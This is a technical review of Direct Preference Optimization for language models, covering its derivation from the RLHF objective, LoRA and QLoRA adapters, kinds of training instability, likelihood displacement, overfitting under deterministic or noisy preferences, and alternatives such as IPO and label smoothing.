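# Direct Preference Optimization and its stability on LoRA adapters and very large models

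## Preference tuning, LoRA adapters and the meanings of instability

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, pushing it to favour the answer marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning and described it as stable. Other researchers have since reported DPO runs that fail midway or make the better answers less likely. Many people also run DPO through LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model whose own weights stay fixed, or on models far larger than those in the original experiments, which had at most 6 billion parameters. When such a run fails, the cause may be DPO itself, the adapter or the size of the model.

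### Log-probabilities, imitation and preference pairs

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To score a finished answer, one feeds the model the prompt and the answer together and reads off the probability of each token given everything before it. The product of these is the probability of the answer, and its logarithm is a sum:

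$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the model, which this literature calls the policy. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is 0.1 and its log-probability is about −2.3. Adding tokens can only lower the log-probability. If every token has probability 0.9, an answer of 20 tokens has a log-probability of about −2.1, and an answer of 200 tokens has one of about −21. Differences between log-probabilities correspond to ratios of probabilities, so a drop of 5 in log-probability makes an answer about 148 times less likely.

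Developers usually start with a model trained to predict the next token on a large body of text, then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers and adjust the weights to raise the log-probabilities of those answers. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, used about a million such examples. SFT trains the model purely to imitate these answers. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that SFT's token-by-token objective is only an indirect proxy for qualities of a whole answer, such as helpfulness or safety.

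A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, so the judgement applies to whole answers. In the classic procedure, the SFT model writes both answers and a person picks one, which is often easier than writing an expert answer. Much of the data is now synthetic. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most popular datasets for DPO and its relatives rely on a strong model to rate the answers of other models. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used a simpler method in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones.

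### The older route: a reward model and reinforcement learning

Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After SFT, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$. They assume that scores relate to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

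Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 higher than the other has a chance of about 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(d)$ over the pairs, where $d$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score.

The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. The full objective also contains a penalty:

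$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

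The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two agree. A value of 3 means that the policy's own answers have, on average, a log-probability 3 higher under the policy than under the reference model, which is a factor of about 20 in probability. Rafailov and colleagues set targets between 3 and 12 in their PPO runs. The setting beta ($\beta$) controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards text that the reward model no longer scores accurately, or settle on a handful of high-scoring answers.

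PPO needs a lot of computing resources because a run usually involves four networks, and because the policy has to generate new answers throughout training. The networks are the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network that predicts future reward. PPO is also difficult to tune because each update relies on a limited number of sampled answers, which makes it very noisy. The value network is meant to reduce that noise, but it also needs training, and Rafailov and colleagues note that it can be hard to optimise.

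In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), a small-scale study of medical question answering, PPO diverged in all four configurations tested, with the loss above 28.9 by step 31. GRPO, another reinforcement-learning method, collapsed on a 7-billion-parameter model between steps 250 and 500 in every configuration, while models of 3 and 3.8 billion parameters did not collapse under identical settings. The researchers trained on a single GPU with a batch size of one and, for PPO, with sparse rewards. These are harsh conditions, and better-equipped teams might have kept the runs going.

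DPO applies a classification loss directly to the preference pairs, using log-probabilities from the policy and the reference model. This removes the need for a separate reward model and for sampling during training.

### LoRA and QLoRA

DPO still has to update the policy's weights, and full fine-tuning, which updates all of them, takes a great deal of memory. An optimiser such as Adam stores running averages for every weight it trains, on top of the weight and its gradient. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation to avoid most of this. LoRA keeps each chosen weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

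$$W' = W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where $r$ is the rank of the adapter. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, but each of its columns is a linear combination of the $r$ columns of $B$, so the adapter can change the layer's output along at most $r$ directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning needs few such directions. On GPT-3, with matrices of full rank 12,288, they found a rank of one or two sufficient for their tasks, which did not include preference training.

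For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 parameters, or 131,072 in total. The full matrix holds 16,777,216, so LoRA trains 128 times fewer. LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, one can permanently add $BA$ to $W$, so the model runs as fast as it did without LoRA.

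$A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and the model initially gives exactly the same probabilities with the adapter as without it. The constant $\alpha$ scales the adapter's contribution and, under Adam, acts much like the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Practice varies on $\alpha$. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, the guide to adapters in a widely used training library, gives twice the rank as the typical value, making $\alpha/r$ equal to 2, but most of the sample commands on the same page use rank 32 with an $\alpha$ of 16, making it one half.

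Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) introduced QLoRA, which stores the frozen base model in 4 bits per weight and converts the weights back to 16 bits for computation. The adapter stays in 16 bits. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes with full 16-bit fine-tuning to under 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional GPU.

### Five things that papers call instability

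Researchers who call DPO unstable may be describing any of five problems, and a remedy for one need not help with another.

Collapse is a sudden failure of training that leaves the model's answers much worse. In *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025), a DPO run with beta at 0.001 reached about 80.9% on MATH-500, a mathematics test, and then collapsed. Runs with beta at 0.01 and 0.1 stayed stable but peaked lower, at about 80.3% and 78.3%. The researchers lowered the learning rate as they raised beta, to keep the first updates similar in size, so the comparison does not isolate beta's effect. Collapse is easy to notice. Lambert advises watching knowledge-heavy tests, where scores normally hardly move during training but can drop by 10 to 20 points in a badly broken run.

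Likelihood displacement is much harder to see from the usual curves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the training loss also falls. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose both begin at −20, and training takes the preferred answer to −25 and the rejected one to −35. The gap has widened from 0 to 10, which lowers the loss, but the preferred answer is now 148 times less likely than at the start. The lost probability must go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse. In one of their tests, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

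Overfitting and overoptimisation often appear together in this literature. A policy overfits when it matches the labels of its training pairs more closely than the evidence behind them warrants. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this as a tendency of DPO when preferences are deterministic, meaning that one answer in a pair always wins. Overoptimisation is a fall in true quality while the training objective keeps improving. The idea comes from work on reward models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised against the second model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) documents the same pattern in DPO, even though DPO has no separate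 reward model to exploit, and in two related losses, on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Researchers are still looking for a remedy with firm guarantees, as in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026).

A run can also finish smoothly and leave the model with lower benchmark scores than before DPO. Lambert quotes a note from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, who found that DPO improved human preference ratings but worsened benchmark results. The effect can depend heavily on the starting model. In the medical study, *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, DPO scored 8 points below SFT on Phi-3-mini and 14 below on Qwen2.5-7B, but 7 above on Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers blame the rejected answers, which they drew at random from the wrong options of exam questions. They argue that a strong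 model learns little from rejecting an obviously wrong option. On the two models that did badly, the loss also fell sharply towards zero near step 400 and then rose to a plateau, which the researchers interpret as reward hacking followed by collapse. The lower scores are clear, but a loss curve is weak evidence for that interpretation.

The fifth problem is sensitivity to settings or to the random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and other chance elements of a run. A method may work well at one learning rate and badly at a nearby one, or give different results in two runs with identical settings. Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates for each new base model, then repeating the best few settings with several seeds. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a full sweep of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, but stretched over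 several days because of "cluster instability", a hardware problem unrelated to the loss.

Small differences between runs may also come from noise in the test. When the Olmo 3 team evaluated the same models repeatedly, scores had a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A one-point loss after DPO is therefore weak evidence of a real change on GPQA, but probably reflects one on MMLU.

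Rafailov and colleagues called DPO stable in a narrower sense, by comparison with RLHF, which they describe as "complex and often unstable". Their theoretical argument concerns the noisy updates of PPO and similar algorithms. In their summarisation experiment, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, with almost no tuning of DPO's beta. PPO's results also worsened more at higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's choice of tokens more random, but this is evidence of robustness in use and provides little information about training. These results are relevant to collapse and sensitivity to settings, relative to PPO. Win rates do not measure whether the preferred answers kept their probability, and the researchers left overoptimisation and models above 6 billion parameters as open questions.

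Later surveys, including *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and one by Srivastava and Aggarwal, also describe DPO as more stable to train than RLHF. Reinforcement learning has meanwhile improved. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert calls RL losses on language models "robust, scalable, effective, and flexible", though RL still needs far more infrastructure than DPO. He also reports that DPO performs slightly worse in several controlled comparisons. Comparisons with the PPO of 2023 are therefore weak evidence that DPO is more stable today.

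## How DPO replaces the reward model with a classification loss

RLHF fits a reward model to the preference pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that maximizes its reward. DPO starts from a known formula for the best policy under any reward. Solving this formula for the reward gives every policy a corresponding reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could fit the policy to the pairs the same way one would fit a reward model.

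### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt $x$ and a fixed reward $r(x,y)$. Let $\ell_\pi(y)$ stand for the log-ratio of an answer: its log-probability under the policy $\pi$ minus its log-probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers, so the RLHF objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y)\big]$$

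Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum without changing which policy is best. Since $r/\beta=\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can then join the reference model's probability inside one logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log g(y)\big],\qquad g(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is nearly a KL divergence between the policy and $g$. The only obstacle is that $g$, summed over all answers, does not come to 1. Dividing it by its own sum fixes that:

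$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sum $Z(x)$ goes by the name of partition function. With it, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the reference model and the reward but not on $\pi$, so only the KL term changes with $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to earlier work.

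The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt had only three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With beta at 1, $\pi^*$ gives them probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. A small beta lets a modest difference in reward override the reference model. With beta at 0.1, the third answer gets a probability of more than 0.999.

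Real prompts have far more than three possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ sums over all of these and the answers of every other length. Nobody can compute this sum exactly, so the formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use.

### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own best policy:

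$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward, beta times the log-ratio, and computing it requires only two models' log-probabilities. The second term is still impractical to compute, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt.

That is enough, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. (Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on a different scale.) One consequence of the model is that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 9 to 1. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and substituting the expression for the reward, one gets

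$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y_w)-\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y_l)\big)$$

The two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel only because both answers belong to the same prompt. Comparing answers to different prompts would leave two different partition functions in the formula.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any reward up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. Adding such an amount changes neither the choices between answers nor the best policy, so comparing answers could not reveal it. Among all the rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one equals beta times the log-ratio of some policy to the reference model.

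The derivation treats a whole answer as one choice, but a language model chooses token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) repeats the derivation with each token as a separate action and arrives at the same loss. In this version, the log-ratio becomes a sum over tokens, and the term that cancels is the value of the starting point, which both answers share.

### Logistic classification on the margin

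The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\,\big[\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_w)-\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the margin, the difference between the two implicit rewards. Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes, uses the same formula. It computes a number for each case, and $\sigma$ converts that number into a probability. In DPO, each case is a pair of answers, the number is the margin, and the result is the probability that the first answer is preferred.

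Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *C-3DPO* that DPO is the usual cross-entropy loss with hard labels, so the target probability for the preferred answer is exactly 1. No finite margin reaches that target, so although the loss is already below 0.007 at a margin of 5, a margin of 10 lowers it further.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero, every predicted probability is one half, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. This holds for any dataset and any beta, so it is a useful check on a new set-up.

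The loss for each preference pair uses four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two answers under the trained model and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so one can compute its two log-probabilities once, before training. According to Lambert, this reduces peak memory by 50%.

Minimising this loss gives the same policy as RLHF only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the pairs cover enough answers to determine the reward, and training reaches the optimum. Scarce or noisy labels can undermine all three conditions.

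### What each part of the gradient does

Differentiating the loss with respect to the policy's weights $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the expression in round brackets pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. Both pushes act on the same weights, so the push against the rejected answer can also lower the preferred answer's log-probability.

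The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong choice. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. Pairs in the wrong order therefore dominate the update, and pairs with a wide margin hardly contribute. (An appendix of the original paper has the two answers swapped inside this weight, which would make it grow with the margin. The main text has it right.)

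The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities appear in the gradient only inside the weight. Removing the weight leaves unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues tried this on summarisation, and the model produced long strings of the word "when". They attribute the failure to lowering the rejected answer's probability without limit. This explanation is plausible, since a log-probability has no lower bound and nothing in the unweighted method slows its fall, but the published evidence is a couple of sample outputs.

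Beta appears in the gradient twice, once in front and once inside the margin. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separates the two roles. Let $h$ be the difference between the log-ratios before multiplication by beta, so that $m=\beta h$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

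At the start, where $h=0$, this is $-\beta/2$. Cutting $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the initial gradient ten times smaller, but it also lets $h$ grow ten times larger before the weight shrinks. The usual description, as in Lambert's *Lecture 6*, is that a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference model and a small one lets it move further away. This covers only the second effect.

Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate and found both effects. The size of the first gradient was proportional to beta, to within about 2%, over a 20-fold range. The final KL divergence rose from 0.54 per token with beta at 0.01 to 0.83 at 0.002, as the usual description would suggest. But at the smallest values of beta, the updates were so weak that the policy hardly moved from the reference model. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient,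 which hides much of this, but Kruzhilov saw the same stalling with AdamW once beta was very small. The usual description is therefore sound for the optimum of the RLHF objective but less reliable for predicting where a run of limited length will end up.

A lower loss is no reason to prefer one beta over another, because the loss depends on $\beta h$ alone. It is 0.313 both for a beta of 0.1 with $h=10$ and for a beta of 0.01 with $h=100$, although the gap between the answers' log-probabilities has changed ten times as much in the second case. Kruzhilov reports runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

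### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, all with models that are small by current standards.

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using GPT-2-large, which has about 0.8 billion parameters. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and used a sentiment classifier to label all six pairs. Because the classifier also served as the true reward, they could plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. Over 22 runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It did better even than a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. This is the most direct test of the derivation, since DPO and PPO optimize the same objective and the researchers could measure both its reward and its KL divergence.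 It is also an easy case, with openings of two to eight tokens and a reward that a classifier can compute.

The summarisation experiment used GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, on Reddit posts and produced the 61% and 57% win rates mentioned earlier, with GPT-4 as judge. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. They agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with one another (67% against 65%), which gives the GPT-4 figures some support. The researchers also tested the same two policies on news articles, which neither had seen in training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%, each at its better sampling temperature.

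The third task was single-turn dialogue, with Pythia-2.8B and a dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic. No SFT model was available, so the researchers made one by fine-tuning Pythia on the preferred answers. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's own preferred answers. It roughly matched "best of 128", which takes far more compute because it samples 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The comparison with PPO is weak here because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the untuned Pythia, so they used best of 128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

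Most runs used a beta of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a peak learning rate of 1e-6, though summarisation used a beta of 0.5. Lambert recalls that it took others until about autumn 2023 to work out the right data and hyperparameters, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates".

DPO was later used on much larger models. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron-4 340B among those trained with DPO or a variant. The 2023 results are good evidence that the derivation works in practice at up to 6 billion parameters, but they provide no evidence about training at 340 billion, and the paper describes no experiments with LoRA adapters.

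### A worked example

For example, with beta at 0.1, the reference model might give the preferred answer in a pair a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −48, so the rejected answer starts out more likely. After some training, the policy might give them −52 and −60, respectively.

The preferred answer's log-ratio is −52 − (−50) = −2, and the rejected answer's is −60 − (−48) = −12. Multiplying by beta gives implicit rewards of −0.2 and −1.2. The margin is −0.2 − (−1.2) = 1.0, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.0)=0.313$, down from 0.693. The classifier now assigns a probability of 73% to the right choice, up from 50%, and this pair's gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27.

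The training is working by all of these measures, even though the preferred answer's log-probability has fallen by 2, which makes it about 7 times less likely than before ($e^2\approx7.4$). The loss improved because the rejected answer became about 160,000 times less likely.

Other policies reach the same loss in quite different ways:

| Policy | Log-probability of preferred answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Margin | Loss | Preferred answer compared with the start |
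|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −50 | −48 | 0 | 0.693 | unchanged |
| The example above | −52 | −60 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 7.4 times less likely |
| Preferred answer rises | −48 | −56 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 7.4 times more likely |
| Both answers fall a long way | −70 | −78 | 1.0 | 0.313 | about 490 million times less likely |

Neither the loss nor the margin distinguishes the last three rows, but the usual training software also records numbers that do. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the guide to a common implementation, lists separate logs for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, the margin, and the log-probabilities. In the example, the preferred answer's implicit reward of −0.2 is the warning sign, because a negative value means that the answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. The same guide notes that the margin typically grows because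 the rejected answers become less likely, rather than because the preferred ones become more likely.

### What the loss constrains and what it leaves free

For each pair, the loss constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios, which measures how far the odds between the two answers have shifted from the reference model's odds. This single constraint cannot determine both of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the answers.

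*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) pointed out within months of DPO's release that multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. They add that once the gap between the answers is wide enough, the weight in the gradient is close to zero, however low both probabilities have fallen. Training then does almost nothing to raise them again.

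The loss can reach its minimum whether the preferred answer's probability rises or falls. Asadi and colleagues give an example in which the reference model assigns the preferred and rejected answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, beta is 1, and the target is for the preferred answer to win ten times out of eleven. The loss is then lowest whenever the preferred answer is exactly 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and the preferred answer has risen, but 0.001 and 0.00005 also satisfy it, and both answers have fallen. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last figure, which would make the ratio 5.) Because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, the preferred answer can rise no higher than about 0.95, while both can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

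This does not contradict the proof that each set of equivalent rewards corresponds to exactly one policy. The proof relies on the probabilities of all answers summing to 1, so they cannot all be scaled up or down by the same factor. But a preference dataset usually has only two answers for each prompt, and the probabilities of both can fall while answers outside the dataset gain what they lose.

The loss does not directly constrain those other answers either. In RLHF, the KL penalty is averaged over answers the policy generates, so it rises if the policy starts producing answers the reference model would not. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the answers in the dataset. Guo and colleagues prove that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs of answers, has the same gradient as a sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each answer's probability according to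 how often it beats the others. The second is zero only if the policy equals the reference model, and it keeps the whole distribution close to that model's. With a finite dataset, the second term covers only the pairs in the data, and it does not penalize changing the probabilities of both answers in a pair by the same factor.

The loss does not determine whether the policy can write good answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ while the probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that limit is about 22,000, so an initial probability of $10^{-30}$ would still be negligible after the increase.

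They tested this with Pythia-1B on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the model's implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs. The same model failed to write any valid routes, even for networks from its training data. A DPO run can therefore show near-perfect accuracy on held-out pairs and still leave the model unable to do the task.

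The implicit reward also generalizes less well to new wording than a separate reward model does. The two can share the same data, loss and starting model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while the implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of the particular tokens in it. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit rewards were less accurate when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Their analysis suggests this is because raising the implicit reward of one answer may not raise that of an answer with the same meaning but different words, and may even lower it.

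## Overfitting when preference labels are few, noisy or against the reference model

DPO sets a target probability of 1 for the preferred answer, which can cause overfitting when only one person compared the two answers and many others would have disagreed. When the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, DPO's updates can also weaken before the policy has reversed that ranking. Both problems come from the loss and the labels, so they can affect a model of any size, with full fine-tuning or with LoRA.

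### Why beta stops mattering when one answer always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that DPO can lose the restraint that beta is meant to provide. They start from the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective. Let $h$ again be the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. Under the best policy,

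$$h^*=\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Beta can therefore restrain the policy only while the reward difference is finite.

The Bradley-Terry model ties that difference to $p$, the share of comparisons that the preferred answer wins:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the preferred answer wins 80% of the time, the reward difference is 1.39. With beta at 1, $h^*$ is also 1.39, and with beta at 0.1 it is 13.9. The reward difference rises to 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. At 100% it is infinite, and so is $h^*$ for every value of beta. The best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, however likely it was under the reference model.

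Few answers would be everyone's choice, but preference datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair of answers. The chosen answer then has 100% of the observed votes, even if one person in five would have chosen the other. Repeating the comparison a few times does not help much. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three independent judges will all choose it 51% of the time.

RLHF relies on the same Bradley-Terry model, so in principle it has the same weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the reward model protects it in practice. Because developers regularise the reward model, it underfits the labels and gives finite scores, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

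### What early stopping changes

The argument describes the limit of indefinitely long training. As the margin grows, DPO's gradient weight shrinks roughly exponentially. For a single pair under plain gradient descent, each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before, if nothing else about the gradient changes. A run of ordinary length therefore stops at a finite margin, and beta still affects how large that margin is. In Kruzhilov's experiments, for example, the final KL divergence varied with beta.

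The argument also assumes that the policy can fit each pair separately. In a real network, all pairs share the same weights, so correct labels on similar prompts can outweigh a wrong one. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse this effect for training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They assume that each answer is a single token and that prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation. If the clusters are well separated and there are enough pairs, the error on new pairs stays near zero even with many flipped labels, and the tolerable share of flips approaches one half as the dataset grows. If the clusters overlap, the policy needs far more data.

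Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about a model's traits and found that accuracy fell at different rates depending on how the data were distributed. Such statements are much simpler than open-ended answers, for which it is harder to define "similar prompts". Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps prevent overfitting, but it halts learning on reliable and unreliable pairs at the same time.

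### IPO's finite target

The infinite reward comes from the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 50% to 80% adds 1.39 to the reward difference, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.75%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which sets an answer's reward to its win rate against random answers from the policy that generated the data. Two such rewards can never differ by more than 1, so their difference divided by beta is always finite.

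For a dataset of pairs, this leads to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The target is an average over both orders of each comparison. The order with the winner first has a target of $1/\beta$ and the reverse order has a target of zero, so the average is $1/(2\beta)$. With beta at 0.1, the target for $h$ is 5, so the odds between the answers should shift by a factor of about 148. With beta at 0.01, the target is 50. If $h$ overshoots the target, the gradient changes sign and reduces $h$, whereas DPO's gradient never changes sign.

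Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that the reference model considers equally likely, and one always wins. IPO's best policy gives the winner a probability of 51% with beta at 10, 62% with beta at 1 and 99.3% with beta at 0.1. DPO's best policy gives it 100% in all three cases.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this by training on three possible answers, with one comparison for each pair and a consistent ranking. Over 18,000 steps and ten random seeds, DPO always converged on the top answer, whatever the value of beta. IPO stayed close to the reference model when beta was large. None of their experiments used a language model or more than four possible answers, so they verify the mathematics but don't measure how much damage the problem does in practice.

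### Label noise and label smoothing

Some preference labels are wrong. *RE-PO*, a recent proposal for handling noisy preference data, lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions and low-effort or adversarial feedback among the causes. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20 to 40% of preferences to be noisy, whether they came from people or language models. Im and Li cite estimates above 25% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of dialogues. The noise in such figures can include ambiguous cases as well as mistakes.

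Label smoothing lowers the target probability from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the assumed share of wrong labels. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators, described this version of the loss in 2023:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

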